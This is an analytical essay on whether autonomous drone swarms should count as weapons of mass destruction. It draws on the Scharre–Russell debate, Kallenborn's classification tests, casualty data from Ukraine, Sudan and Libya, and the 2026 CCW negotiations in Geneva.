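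Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, replied in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that December. His employer, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), posted the opening as CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Scharre thought the film worked well as propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reproduces the core of his case, which is that the film depends on four assumptions:

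- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defences against them exist.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre called these assumptions questionable at best. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones, and chicken wire could stop the drones in the film. He added that nothing could keep terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology was already too common. If he is right, a treaty would not prevent small attacks.

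Russell and colleagues answered point by point, in a reply that Scharre called thorough, according to CNAS (2018). Russell had already told Crowder that he knew of no defence that worked against a large swarm. A naval laser could bring down only one fairly large drone at a time, and defenders using their own drones would have to station them almost everywhere. On terrorists, he pointed out that recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has kept anyone from mass-producing them. He said a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise keep large quantities off the market, even if it could not stop an amateur from building one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he added that 75 million Kalashnikov rifles are in private hands, and he thought it naive to expect that only well-trained Western armies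 would have swarms once factories made millions of drones.

By early 2018, the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about how governments and armies would react to it. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted that non-State actors would carry out larger drone attacks, with more autonomy and eventually swarming. But he doubted that such groups would ever reach a scale that justified the term "weapons of mass destruction".

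Scharre is more convincing about terrorists than about states, because two of his four assumptions apply only to terrorists. A reader commenting on *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* argued that terrorists might find it easier to drive a truck into a crowd, but that a state could value being able to threaten much of a city from a shipping container. Chicken wire can protect a window or a parked aircraft, but it does little for people in the street.

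Scharre's point about incentives is harder to answer. He told Breaking Defense that the bigger the threat becomes, the more people will invest in countermeasures, and the article suggests that a surprise attack by a swarm might work only once. It is also unclear whether armies want these weapons. About three years after the film, a commenter on the essay *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* noted that nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, although Russell had told Crowder that a crash programme could produce them in under two years. Secret programmes may exist, but the lack of visible development gives some support to Scharre's doubt that governments will mass-produce tiny drones for killing crowds.

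### Kallenborn's three tests

Kallenborn defines a drone swarm as several unmanned vehicles or weapons that share a goal and adjust their behaviour by communicating with one another. The thousand drones that formed pictures at the 2018 Winter Olympics were not a swarm, because they followed a programmed routine. He calls large groups of drones that don't communicate this way "drones en masse". They are easier to build than swarms, and a defender can't disrupt them by jamming links between drones, because they have none. By this definition, Russell's million drones would not be a swarm if each hunted for targets without communicating with the others.

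To find a definition of WMD that he could apply to swarms, Kallenborn sorted the many official American definitions into two classes, but he rejected both. Definitions by type list nuclear, chemical, biological and sometimes other weapons, but give no rule for adding a new one. Definitions by effect cover anything that kills enough people, including the airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001. He also rejected the UN's 1948 definition, which he misdates to 1946, because it covers weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to weapons such as chemical and biological ones. Those include the ricin pellet that killed one man, the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov, so almost any weapon would qualify.

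He asked instead why governments treat these weapons differently, and he drew three tests from the answer.

A weapon meets the **degree of harm** test if it can easily cause mass casualties. Kallenborn thinks swarms meet it because their size has no fixed limit, and his example is 10,000 drones, each with large bombs and missiles. Such a swarm is closer to a large air force than to a container of cheap drones, and it would meet the test even if every drone had a pilot. He concedes that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (2020) groups them with chemical weapons, some biological weapons and possibly low-yield nuclear weapons.

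The **morality** test is whether a weapon inevitably endangers civilians. Wind can blow gas or germs into a town, and a nuclear blast is too large to spare one. Swarms in general do not meet this test, because people can approve each target. Kallenborn argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms do, because their software cannot reliably tell a rifle from a rake or recognise that a soldier is wounded. The risk is greater when the weapon can move. South Korea has a gun turret that can choose its own targets in the demilitarised zone, where there are few civilians, but a turret on wheels could move into areas where civilians live. Communication between drones also adds to the risk, since one drone that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one can pass the error to all the others.

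The **method of action** test is whether a weapon kills in an unusual way that requires special defences. Disease, poison and radiation kill in such ways, so governments buy vaccines, gas masks and radiation detectors. Swarms fail this test because a drone carrying explosives kills in the same way as a grenade.

Kallenborn concludes that swarms as a class are not weapons of mass destruction but that armed, fully autonomous ones are. He never explains why passing two of the three tests is enough. By his own account, radiological weapons do not easily cause mass casualties, yet they have been on the UN list since 1948, so passing the harm test cannot be a requirement. Swarms fail the method-of-action test outright, and that test is the closest to existing law, because the chemical and biological conventions base their bans on the agent and its purpose and do not require a weapon to be indiscriminate.

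He also concedes that swarms would be poor at some of the jobs states use weapons of mass destruction for. A deterrent has to be reliable, but an enemy can shoot drones down, jam them or mislead their software. The study cites a count of 537 anti-drone systems on the market. Noise and numbers make swarms a bad choice for secret assassinations, and short battery life limits their ability to close off an area. He expects them to do best against infantry and crowds of civilians. The evidence on defences is mixed. In one model of an attack on an American destroyer, eight drones were enough to overwhelm its defences and score about four hits, though jamming would have reduced the number of hits considerably.

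### Why better targeting weakens the morality test

Kallenborn's morality test depends on a technical weakness that engineers are trying to fix. He says armed autonomous swarms qualify as weapons of mass destruction only until software can distinguish civilians from soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose arguments he discusses, thinks robots could eventually do this better than people, since they feel no fear or anger and lose little by holding their fire. If Arkin is right, a swarm could one day stop qualifying after a software update, even if it still carried the same explosives.

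The same update could make the swarm more dangerous. Russell's article in Issues in Science and Technology describes a swarm that kills all males between 12 and 60 in a city, or all members of one ethnic or religious group. Such a swarm would identify its targets accurately, but would not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Russell thinks both sides of the debate have paid too much attention to accidental deaths. Kallenborn partly agrees, and told the Future of Life Institute that better targeting could itself be a danger. Armies gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because they could not control where the agent went, and precise drones might remove that reason for restraint.

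A mass killer also needs less accurate target recognition than an army does. According to *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, front-line drones still rely on pilots because they must tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy. An attacker who wants to kill everybody in a district doesn't need to make that distinction. Russell told Crowder that 90 percent reliability would be enough for a drone used in mass attacks, and that even 50 percent would be fine.

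The morality test therefore misclassifies the swarms that worry Russell most. It would not class a swarm that identifies members of an ethnic group perfectly as a weapon of mass destruction, but it would include a swarm that identifies targets poorly and that an army uses only against ships at sea, unless that limited use counted in its favour.

### Deaths per operator

Lethality per operator avoids this problem because it does not depend on whom the weapon kills. The calculation is:

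deaths = units launched × share that reach and hit a target × deaths per hit

lethality per operator = deaths ÷ operators

The table applies it to a surprise attack on unprotected civilians in a dense city. The sarin column uses two published figures, Kallenborn's median lethal dose on the skin of 2.04 grams, which kills half the people who receive it, and the Office of Technology Assessment's estimate of 400 to 800 deaths from 1,000 kilograms.

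| | Rifle platoon | Autonomous swarm | Sarin from one aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units launched | 8,400 bullets (assumed: 40 soldiers with 210 each) | 10,000 drones (assumed) | 490,000 median lethal doses (1,000 kg ÷ 2.04 g) |
| Share that reach and hit | 10% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) | 0.16–0.33% (worked back from the death estimate) |
| Deaths per hit | 0.25 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 0.5 (from the definition of the dose) |
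| Deaths | 210 | 1,000 | 400–800 |
| Operators | 40 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 2 (assumed) |
| Deaths per operator | About 5 | 1,000 | 200–400 |

On these assumptions, the swarm kills about five times as many people as the platoon, but almost 200 times as many per operator. A platoon could kill more people than estimated. In Las Vegas in 2017, one gunman fired more than 1,000 rounds into a concert crowd and killed 60 people.

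The swarm figure is much less certain than the others, because nobody has measured the share of drones that would hit in such an attack. If defences, crashes and wasted drones cut that share to 1 percent, the swarm would kill 100 people, fewer than the platoon. The sarin column shows how large such losses can be. Only about one dose in 300 to 600 reaches a victim, and the true loss is greater, because most victims would breathe the gas and the lethal inhaled dose is far smaller. Claims about what a million drones could do often leave out such losses.

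The definition of an operator matters just as much. If unloading, charging and arming 10,000 drones takes 100 people, and they all count as operators, the swarm's figure falls from 1,000 to 10. Counting 18 ground crew would also lower the sarin figure, to between 20 and 40, which is above the swarm's. Russell's claim that a few people could launch an enormous attack therefore depends on automatic launching and charging as well as drones that choose their own targets.

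A rule based on total deaths would not separate swarms from ordinary weapons. Five rifle platoons, or enough artillery, would kill as many people as the swarm in the table. As a rough yardstick, Kallenborn's *In Defense of ‘WMD’* counts a swarm as capable of mass destruction if it has 1,000 drones that each carry as much explosive as a hand grenade. With the table's hit rate and one death per hit, that swarm would kill 100 people, fewer than Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb did. Each charge might kill several people in a dense crowd, but so might a hand grenade.

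Lethality per operator excludes rifles, but a cut-off would still be hard to choose. McVeigh's truck bomb killed 168 people, and the 19 hijackers of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000, or about 157 each. The sarin estimate starts at 200, so a cut-off low enough to include sarin would be barely above the truck bomb's death toll. It might also include rocket artillery. The American M270 launcher has a crew of three and can fire 12 rockets that scatter 7,728 bomblets. If a tenth of the bomblets killed one person each, that would be about 258 deaths per crew member.

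Unlike these weapons, an autonomous swarm may kill more people per operator as it grows. A second truck bomb usually needs a second driver, and a second launcher needs a second crew, so deaths per operator stay about the same. A second container of autonomous drones may need no extra operators, so deaths per operator can double. A rule based on this growth would include autonomous swarms and exclude rifles, truck bombs and most artillery. But it would also exclude sarin sprayed from aircraft, because each extra aircraft needs a crew. Because this recognised weapon of mass destruction lacks the feature that makes swarms alarming, the comparison favours a separate rule for swarms over adding them to the old category.

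### What the label would change in law

Kallenborn names three treaties that restrict weapons of mass destruction without defining the term. The Seabed Treaty, in force since 1972, forbids states from placing them on the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone. The Outer Space Treaty bans them in orbit and on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The third, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, expired in 2009. Kallenborn recommends that governments formally declare that the treaties still in force apply to armed, fully autonomous swarms.

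These treaties would do little about the attack that Russell describes. Neither would stop a state from building a million drones, storing them on land or sending them into a city. The Seabed Treaty could apply to underwater swarms that lie dormant on the ocean floor, which Kallenborn considers plausible. The Outer Space Treaty would affect armed satellites that operate as a swarm, but not rotor drones, which cannot fly in a vacuum. The United States would also have to abandon the narrow reading of that treaty that Arthur Goldberg gave the Senate in 1967.

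Kallenborn recognises that extending the treaties to cover swarms carries a risk. A state that wanted swarms in space or on the seabed might leave the relevant treaty, which would also free it to put nuclear weapons there. He thinks states may have to accept limits on swarms to avoid that outcome. A government that cares most about the nuclear ban could just as reasonably refuse to add swarms to it.

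The label might also serve as grounds for military intervention. President Obama warned Syria in 2012 that using chemical weapons would change his view of American involvement, and President Trump ordered strikes in 2017 and 2018 after chemical attacks there. Kallenborn wants governments to debate whether using swarms should have similar consequences. In the Modern War Institute article, he suggests that an attack on civilians with 10,000 drones might justify intervention, while two drones sent against a military base in an ongoing war probably would not.

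How to classify swarms between those two cases remains unsettled. Kallenborn proposes a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the power of their weapons, but he admits that an adversary facing a limit of 1,000 drones might build a swarm of 999. Russell argues in Issues in Science and Technology that a war fought with swarms could escalate smoothly from ten deaths to a hundred thousand, without any clear line like the first use of a nuclear weapon.

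### The Iraq objection

Many critics want to abandon the term "weapons of mass destruction" because of how the American government used it before invading Iraq in 2003. The government accused Iraq of hiding chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the war. The critics argue that the term made these weapons sound as dangerous as nuclear bombs. If they are right, extending it to drones would give governments another way to exaggerate a threat.

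Kallenborn's *In Defense of 'WMD'* accepts that the term has flaws but argues that the alternatives are worse. "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) is more precise, but it groups an acid attack with a bomb that destroys a city. It also gives no reason to include or exclude a new weapon, whereas "mass destruction" at least suggests a test.

He also cites a *Washington Post* poll from December 2012, in which 17 percent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria. Support rose to 63 percent if the government used chemical weapons on its people, and to 70 percent if it lost control of those weapons. He concludes that people take chemical weapons seriously in their own right, so they do not have to be misled by the broader term to support a war.

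The poll weakens the critics' case, but it also weakens his. It covered chemical weapons specifically, so it cannot show that calling something a weapon of mass destruction changes anyone's mind. People may object to gas because of a century of horror at it, and giving drones the same label would not make people feel that horror about drones.

Kallenborn also cites the success of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. All five permanent members of the Security Council have joined these treaties, but not all five have joined the landmine ban. Yet he told the Future of Life Institute that armies gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because they did not find them useful. If low military value made those bans possible, the label "weapon of mass destruction" would not produce a similar ban on drones that armies want.

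Russell has considered a narrower remedy that doesn't require classing swarms as weapons of mass destruction. At a meeting in late 2019, supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons discussed setting a minimum size and explosive payload, which would rule out small antipersonnel drones but allow autonomous tanks and submarines. The idea was modelled on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced exploding projectiles under 400 grams. In Issues in Science and Technology, Russell calls such a deal better than nothing but far from ideal, because it would let machines decide whom to kill and manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons.

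## Drones used in large numbers in Ukraine and Libya

Russia and Ukraine now use small armed drones by the million, so their war provides real figures on how many people such drones kill. In 2025 Ukraine used roughly 40 drones for each Russian soldier that drones killed. Armies in the First World War fired more than 700 gas shells for each death from gas. But no army has launched the kind of swarm that Russell describes, and nearly all the drones in this war had human pilots, so the figures are limited evidence about autonomous swarms.

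### How many drones each side makes

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers into a target using live video from the drone's camera. A basic one costs about $400 to $500. In July 2026 President Zelensky said that Ukraine makes 10 million drones of all kinds a year and aims for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). That same month, *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) put expected FPV output for the year at 6 to 7 million. By November, РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* estimated it at 8 to 9 million.

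Some figures measure purchases instead of production. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that deliveries through the ministry's procurement agency reached almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025. That is a rise of about 270 percent, not the 370 percent in the title, and the figure excludes drones that brigades and volunteers buy themselves.

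Most figures for Russia come from its enemy, Ukraine. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service estimated that Russia planned to make about 2 million FPVs in 2025. For the larger drones that Russia sends against cities, the estimates for 2026 differ by a factor of more than three. General Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in January that Russia planned to make 1,000 a day, or 365,000 a year (Литвин, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*, 2026). Ukrainian military intelligence later put Russia's order for the year at just over 100,000 (Katola, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, 2026). These could both be right, since the first is a goal and the second is an order. Ukraine also wants to make 1,000 long-range drones a day, but makes about 300 (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026).

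At $500 each, 6 to 9 million FPV drones would cost $3 billion to $4.5 billion, which supports the view that only states or state-backed groups can build drones on this scale.

### Civilian deaths

The UN's Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) counts civilians killed and injured by short-range drones, which are largely FPVs. Its annual figures more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (Farge, 2026) gives the mission's count for the first half of 2026. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* reports that July was the worst month of the war up to then, and HRMMU's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026) reports that the toll had fallen by October.

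| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 |
| January–June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 |

These figures are minimums, and they leave out a larger share of the people killed by Ukrainian drones than of those killed by Russian drones, because the mission has no access to Russian-held territory. In October it verified 12 civilian deaths there from all weapons, while Russian authorities claimed at least 90.

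Short-range drones are the main danger to civilians near the front, but they do not cause most civilian deaths nationwide. In October, long-range missiles and drones killed 177 people and glide bombs killed 92. The mission counts long-range drones together with missiles, so its figures do not give a total for all drones. Older weapons also remain far deadlier in single large attacks. On 2 November, several bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha where people had gathered to collect aid. Ukrainian authorities counted 72 dead, according to HRMMU's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). The mission recorded fewer civilian deaths from short-range drones in all of October.

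### Drones used per soldier killed

The most complete figures are for Ukrainian drones and Russian soldiers in 2025. Ukraine's defence ministry said that its forces received about 3 million FPVs that year. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, estimated that Russia had about 415,000 soldiers killed or wounded in 2025. By its estimates for the whole war, about a quarter of Russian casualties die. Roman Kostenko, a member of Ukraine's parliament, told *The New York Times* in 2025 that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. Together these give:

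415,000 casualties × 25% killed × 70% caused by drones ≈ 73,000 deaths

3,000,000 drones ÷ 73,000 deaths ≈ 41 drones per death

The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 80. The low end assumes that Ukraine used only 2 million FPVs and that drones caused 80 percent of casualties. The high end assumes 4.5 million and 60 percent. The estimate understates how deadly a drone aimed at a person is, because many of the FPVs attacked vehicles, guns or buildings, or were still in storage at the end of the year. But it also includes deaths caused by larger drones that drop bombs and fly home, which overstates how deadly FPVs are.

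If Ukraine used 6 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026 and they killed no more soldiers than in 2025, the number of drones used per death would rise to between about 80 and 125. Ten times as many drones need not kill ten times as many people, because soldiers adapt. According to РБК-Україна, the large number of FPVs made Russia switch from assaults by groups of 30 to 50 soldiers to other methods. Each drone can hit fewer people when soldiers move alone or in pairs.

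### Gas shells used per death

Augustin Prentiss, an officer in the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, estimated in *Chemicals in War* (1937) that armies fired about 66 million gas shells in the First World War. With the usual estimate of about 90,000 gas deaths:

66,000,000 shells ÷ 90,000 deaths ≈ 730 shells per death

This probably overstates how deadly the shells were, because some victims died from gas released from cylinders or fired from projectors. The death toll is also doubtful, because about 56,000 of the deaths in Prentiss's tables were Russian, and Russian records were poor. Without those deaths, the figure would be about 1,900 shells per death.

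| | Ukrainian FPVs, 2025 | Gas shells, 1914–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Units used | About 3 million | About 66 million |
| Deaths | About 73,000 | About 90,000 |
| Units per death | About 40 (range 20–80) | About 730 (up to 1,900) |
| Units per person killed or injured | About 10 | About 50 |

An FPV drone was therefore about 18 times as deadly as a gas shell. Gas mostly injured people, but counting deaths and injuries together, the drone still caused about five times as many casualties. Ordinary shells were also deadlier than gas shells. Armies fired some 1.4 billion shells of all kinds in the First World War, and if artillery killed four or five million soldiers, it took about 300 shells to kill one.

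A $500 quadcopter is more lethal per weapon than the shells that led states to ban gas warfare in 1925, which is further evidence that the ban on chemical weapons does not rest on lethality per weapon. Troops had masks by 1916, and gas would have killed many more people in an unprotected town, but soldiers in Ukraine also have protection, so a fair comparison would have to remove it from both sides. The comparison does not make drones a weapon of mass destruction, since a good sniper's rifle would also be more lethal than gas by this measure.

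### Who chooses the target

*Deadly drones* (HRMMU, 2025) reports that the short-range drones on both sides are remote-controlled and that most send live video to their operators. A year later Danielle Bell, who heads the mission, still described FPVs as drones whose operator can see the target in real time (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN signals major rise in Ukraine-Russia war civilian deaths, injuries*). People near the front told Bell's team that they felt tracked by drones while gardening, cycling or walking their dogs. If the residents are right, pilots watched them on a screen and attacked anyway, which counts against Kallenborn's view that a human approving each target keeps a swarm from being indiscriminate.

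Automation has gone furthest in the last few hundred metres of flight. The pilot picks out a vehicle or a soldier on the screen, and software keeps the drone on course even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so that one or two drones could achieve what had taken eight or nine. Bondar also found that only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-equipped. The AI-equipped share has grown since, but neither army publishes it.

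Ukraine has used coordinated groups of drones on a small scale. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 attacks, usually with three drones at a time. A person decided whether to attack, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. This is close to a swarm in Kallenborn's sense, but not to a fully autonomous one. A three-drone mission needed three people instead of nine, so the number of drones per person rose from a third to one.

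In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out small-scale attacks on Russian equipment without human oversight. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets on its own. Neither source was neutral, since Saker had a product to sell and Ukraine was at war with Russia. No public investigation appears to have confirmed that either drone killed a person whom no human had chosen as a target.

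The need for pilots therefore still limits drone numbers, though it limits how many can fly at once more than how many can fly in a year. If a crew of three sent out ten drones a day, it would use 3,650 in a year and, at 41 drones per death, kill about 90 people, or 30 per crew member. Those deaths would be spread over a year, whereas in Russell's scenario one person kills thousands in an afternoon. At the same pace, flying 6 to 9 million drones in a year would take about 5,000 to 7,400 people on duty every day, not counting replacements for those who were tired, wounded or killed.

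### What jamming, nets and interceptors do

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets. Zelensky said that video had confirmed about 820,000 drone hits in 2025. Dividing that number by 3 million FPVs gives a similar hit rate, about 27 percent, although reusable bombers made some of the hits.

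Jamming is a major cause of these failures, and both armies have found two ways around it. One is to control the drone through a thin optical fibre that it unwinds as it flies. Jammers cannot affect the fibre, but the drone still needs a pilot. The other is automatic guidance. Jamming therefore lowers the hit rate for now, but it also gives both armies a strong reason to hand more of the attack over to software.

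Nets are a cruder defense and work against drones with any kind of guidance. Farge describes nets criss-crossing the front to protect soldiers and civilians, and patrols that shoot down drones along roads. This supports Scharre's remark about chicken wire more than his critics might expect, although people could hang these nets only because they already knew where the drones would come.

Ukraine defends against long-range drones with guns, missiles, jamming and cheap interceptor drones that ram the attacker. *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces shot down 3,500 drones in May 2026, but the share intercepted can't be calculated without the number launched. Ukraine's air force gave both figures for one night, 7 September 2025, when it said Russia sent 810 drones and decoys along with 13 missiles, and defenders shot down or jammed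 747 of the drones. At least four people died, about one for every 200 drones even if drones caused all the deaths.

Attackers also adapt. Syrskyi expected Russia to raise the share of faster, jet-powered drones in its attacks from a quarter to half. Heavy raids can still kill many people in a well-defended city. HRMMU said 33 people died in three days of intense strikes on Kyiv at the start of December 2026, according to NV's *33 killed as Kyiv endures 3 days of intense Russian strikes* (2026).

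### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known report of an autonomous attack comes from Libya, where the drone war was earlier and much smaller than Ukraine's. In March 2021 a panel of experts that monitored the UN arms embargo on Libya described fighting from the previous spring. The UN-recognised Government of National Accord was driving back the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down" Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter of about 7 kilograms that dives at its target and explodes.

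The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and said that such systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". It said that Haftar's forces suffered heavy losses from drones in general, but it did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 or establish that one had attacked in autonomous mode. News outlets around the world nevertheless reported that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. Kallenborn, writing about the panel's report in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought an autonomous attack quite possible but not proved.

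The manufacturer, STM, denied this in 2021, when its chief executive said the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, and its advertising had promoted the drone's autonomous abilities. The wreckage could not settle the matter, because a Kargu-2 looks the same after an attack whether a person or its software picked the target. Inspectors would need the drone's records or the operator's testimony. Anyone enforcing a law that applied only to fully autonomous weapons would face this problem after every attack.

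Libya is also a poor example of terrorists getting hold of autonomous weapons, because the users were forces of a recognised government with Turkish military support. The panel did find that Turkey had broken the arms embargo by sending the weapons. It did not report large numbers of Kargu-2s or any swarm.

### Armed groups and undefended places

Sudan is the strongest recent case of drone use in a war with an armed group. The army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a former state paramilitary force, since April 2023, and both sides use drones. According to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), the UN human rights office counted at least 1,390 civilians killed in the first half of 2026, more than 80 percent of them by drones. Drones therefore killed over 1,100 civilians, more than two and a half times the toll from short-range drones in Ukraine in the same months. Drones killed another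 306 people in the first three weeks of October, according to Global Arab Network's *UN Reports 306 Deaths in Sudan Drone Attacks During October* (2026).

These totals combine the army's attacks with the RSF's, so they can't show how many people the RSF killed. Individual attacks show more clearly what an armed group like the RSF can do. In December 2025 drones struck a kindergarten and a hospital in the town of Kalogi. The World Health Organization counted 114 dead, 63 of them children, and local officials blamed the RSF. Both sides in Sudan have far fewer drones than Russia or Ukraine, but some are large aircraft that carry bombs or missiles, and most towns have no defence against them.

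In a much-cited attack in October 2023, drones carrying explosives hit a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria. Syria's health ministry counted 89 dead, including women and children who had come to watch. The government blamed armed opponents, but no group claimed responsibility. At the rate of deaths per drone in Ukraine, killing that many people would take about 3,600 drones. A few drones did so in Homs because the victims stood close together in the open and nobody expected an attack.

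The groups with the most capable drones usually have a state supplying them. UN experts have traced the drones of Yemen's Houthi movement to Iranian designs and parts. Investigators have linked some of the RSF's weapons to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming the group.

Nobody has sent a true autonomous swarm against an undefended city, and neither the Ukrainian figures nor those from Homs and Kalogi are a good substitute. At the Ukrainian rate, 10,000 drones would kill about 240 people, roughly a quarter of the 1,000 deaths assumed in the earlier harm calculation. But those drones attacked soldiers who had jammers, trenches and years of practice. The attacks in Homs and Kalogi killed far more people per drone, but a second wave would have found fewer crowds, since people run indoors. Software would then determine how many drones followed them through windows, chased the same person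 or hit a wall, and no army has tested such software on a city.

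## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have handled autonomous weapons under a treaty on conventional weapons, outside the law on weapons of mass destruction. Talks under that treaty began in Geneva in 2014. In November 2026 the treaty's 128 members agreed to spend two more years drafting an international instrument, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. Drafts from these talks include limits on how many targets a weapon may attack, for how long and over what area. Such limits could reduce the number of people one operator can kill, even if drones are not classified as weapons of mass destruction.

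### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. It is a framework agreement with five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add a sixth protocol. The CCW works by consensus, so all its members, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, would have to accept it.

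Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member of the US delegation, notes that a majority of members can require a conference to negotiate a new protocol. By September 2026, 70 of the 128 members already supported negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But Liu's *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) points out that opponents could agree to negotiate and still block the protocol at the end.

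In 1995 the members agreed by consensus on a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all later joined it. But armies had little need for such lasers, whereas they now use drones by the million.

### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Despite its name, it consists of government delegations. Many of them favour banning some autonomous weapons outright and regulating the others, which Switzerland called a "two-tier approach" in the transcript published as United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

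The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or have effects that the user cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. For all other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a responsible chain of command, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time.

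The ban adds less than it seems to, because the laws of war already prohibit using any weapon to attack indiscriminately or cause unnecessary suffering. When Türkiye accepted the group's final text in September, it stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a stricter ban. It recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and allowing the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and military radars (ICRC, 2026). A bridge that becomes a target only when an army uses it would not qualify. This rule would prohibit both the face-recognising drones in *Slaughterbots* and a swarm sent against infantry.

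The group defines these weapons by what they can do. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates on 4 September that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its main function matters, according to a United Nations transcript. Purpose does matter under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which permits toxic chemicals held for peaceful purposes. A capability test would simplify one problem from Libya, where nobody could tell from the wreckage whether a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, because investigators would need to establish only that it could have.

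But the definition may leave out some large swarms. The chair explained that it covers a system if people specify only a category of targets, such as tanks, and the software decides which ones to attack. The wording distinguishes this from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the attack's planners have identified. A thousand drones sent against one chosen column of vehicles could therefore apparently fall outside the definition, however they divided up the vehicles among themselves.

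The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others had weakened it by insisting on late changes. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethics, or whether a system is predictable and reliable. Austria complained at a later meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but still considered the report a solid basis for negotiating a treaty.

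### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members held their Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 21 November. They can start work on new rules at these periodic meetings. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The conference missed its Friday deadline and agreed on something weaker early on Saturday.

The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an international instrument. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which states can regulate, which keeps the two-part plan in place. According to Jurist, the experts will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework after drafting the text. The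 members will therefore have to settle the most disputed question at the end, again by consensus.

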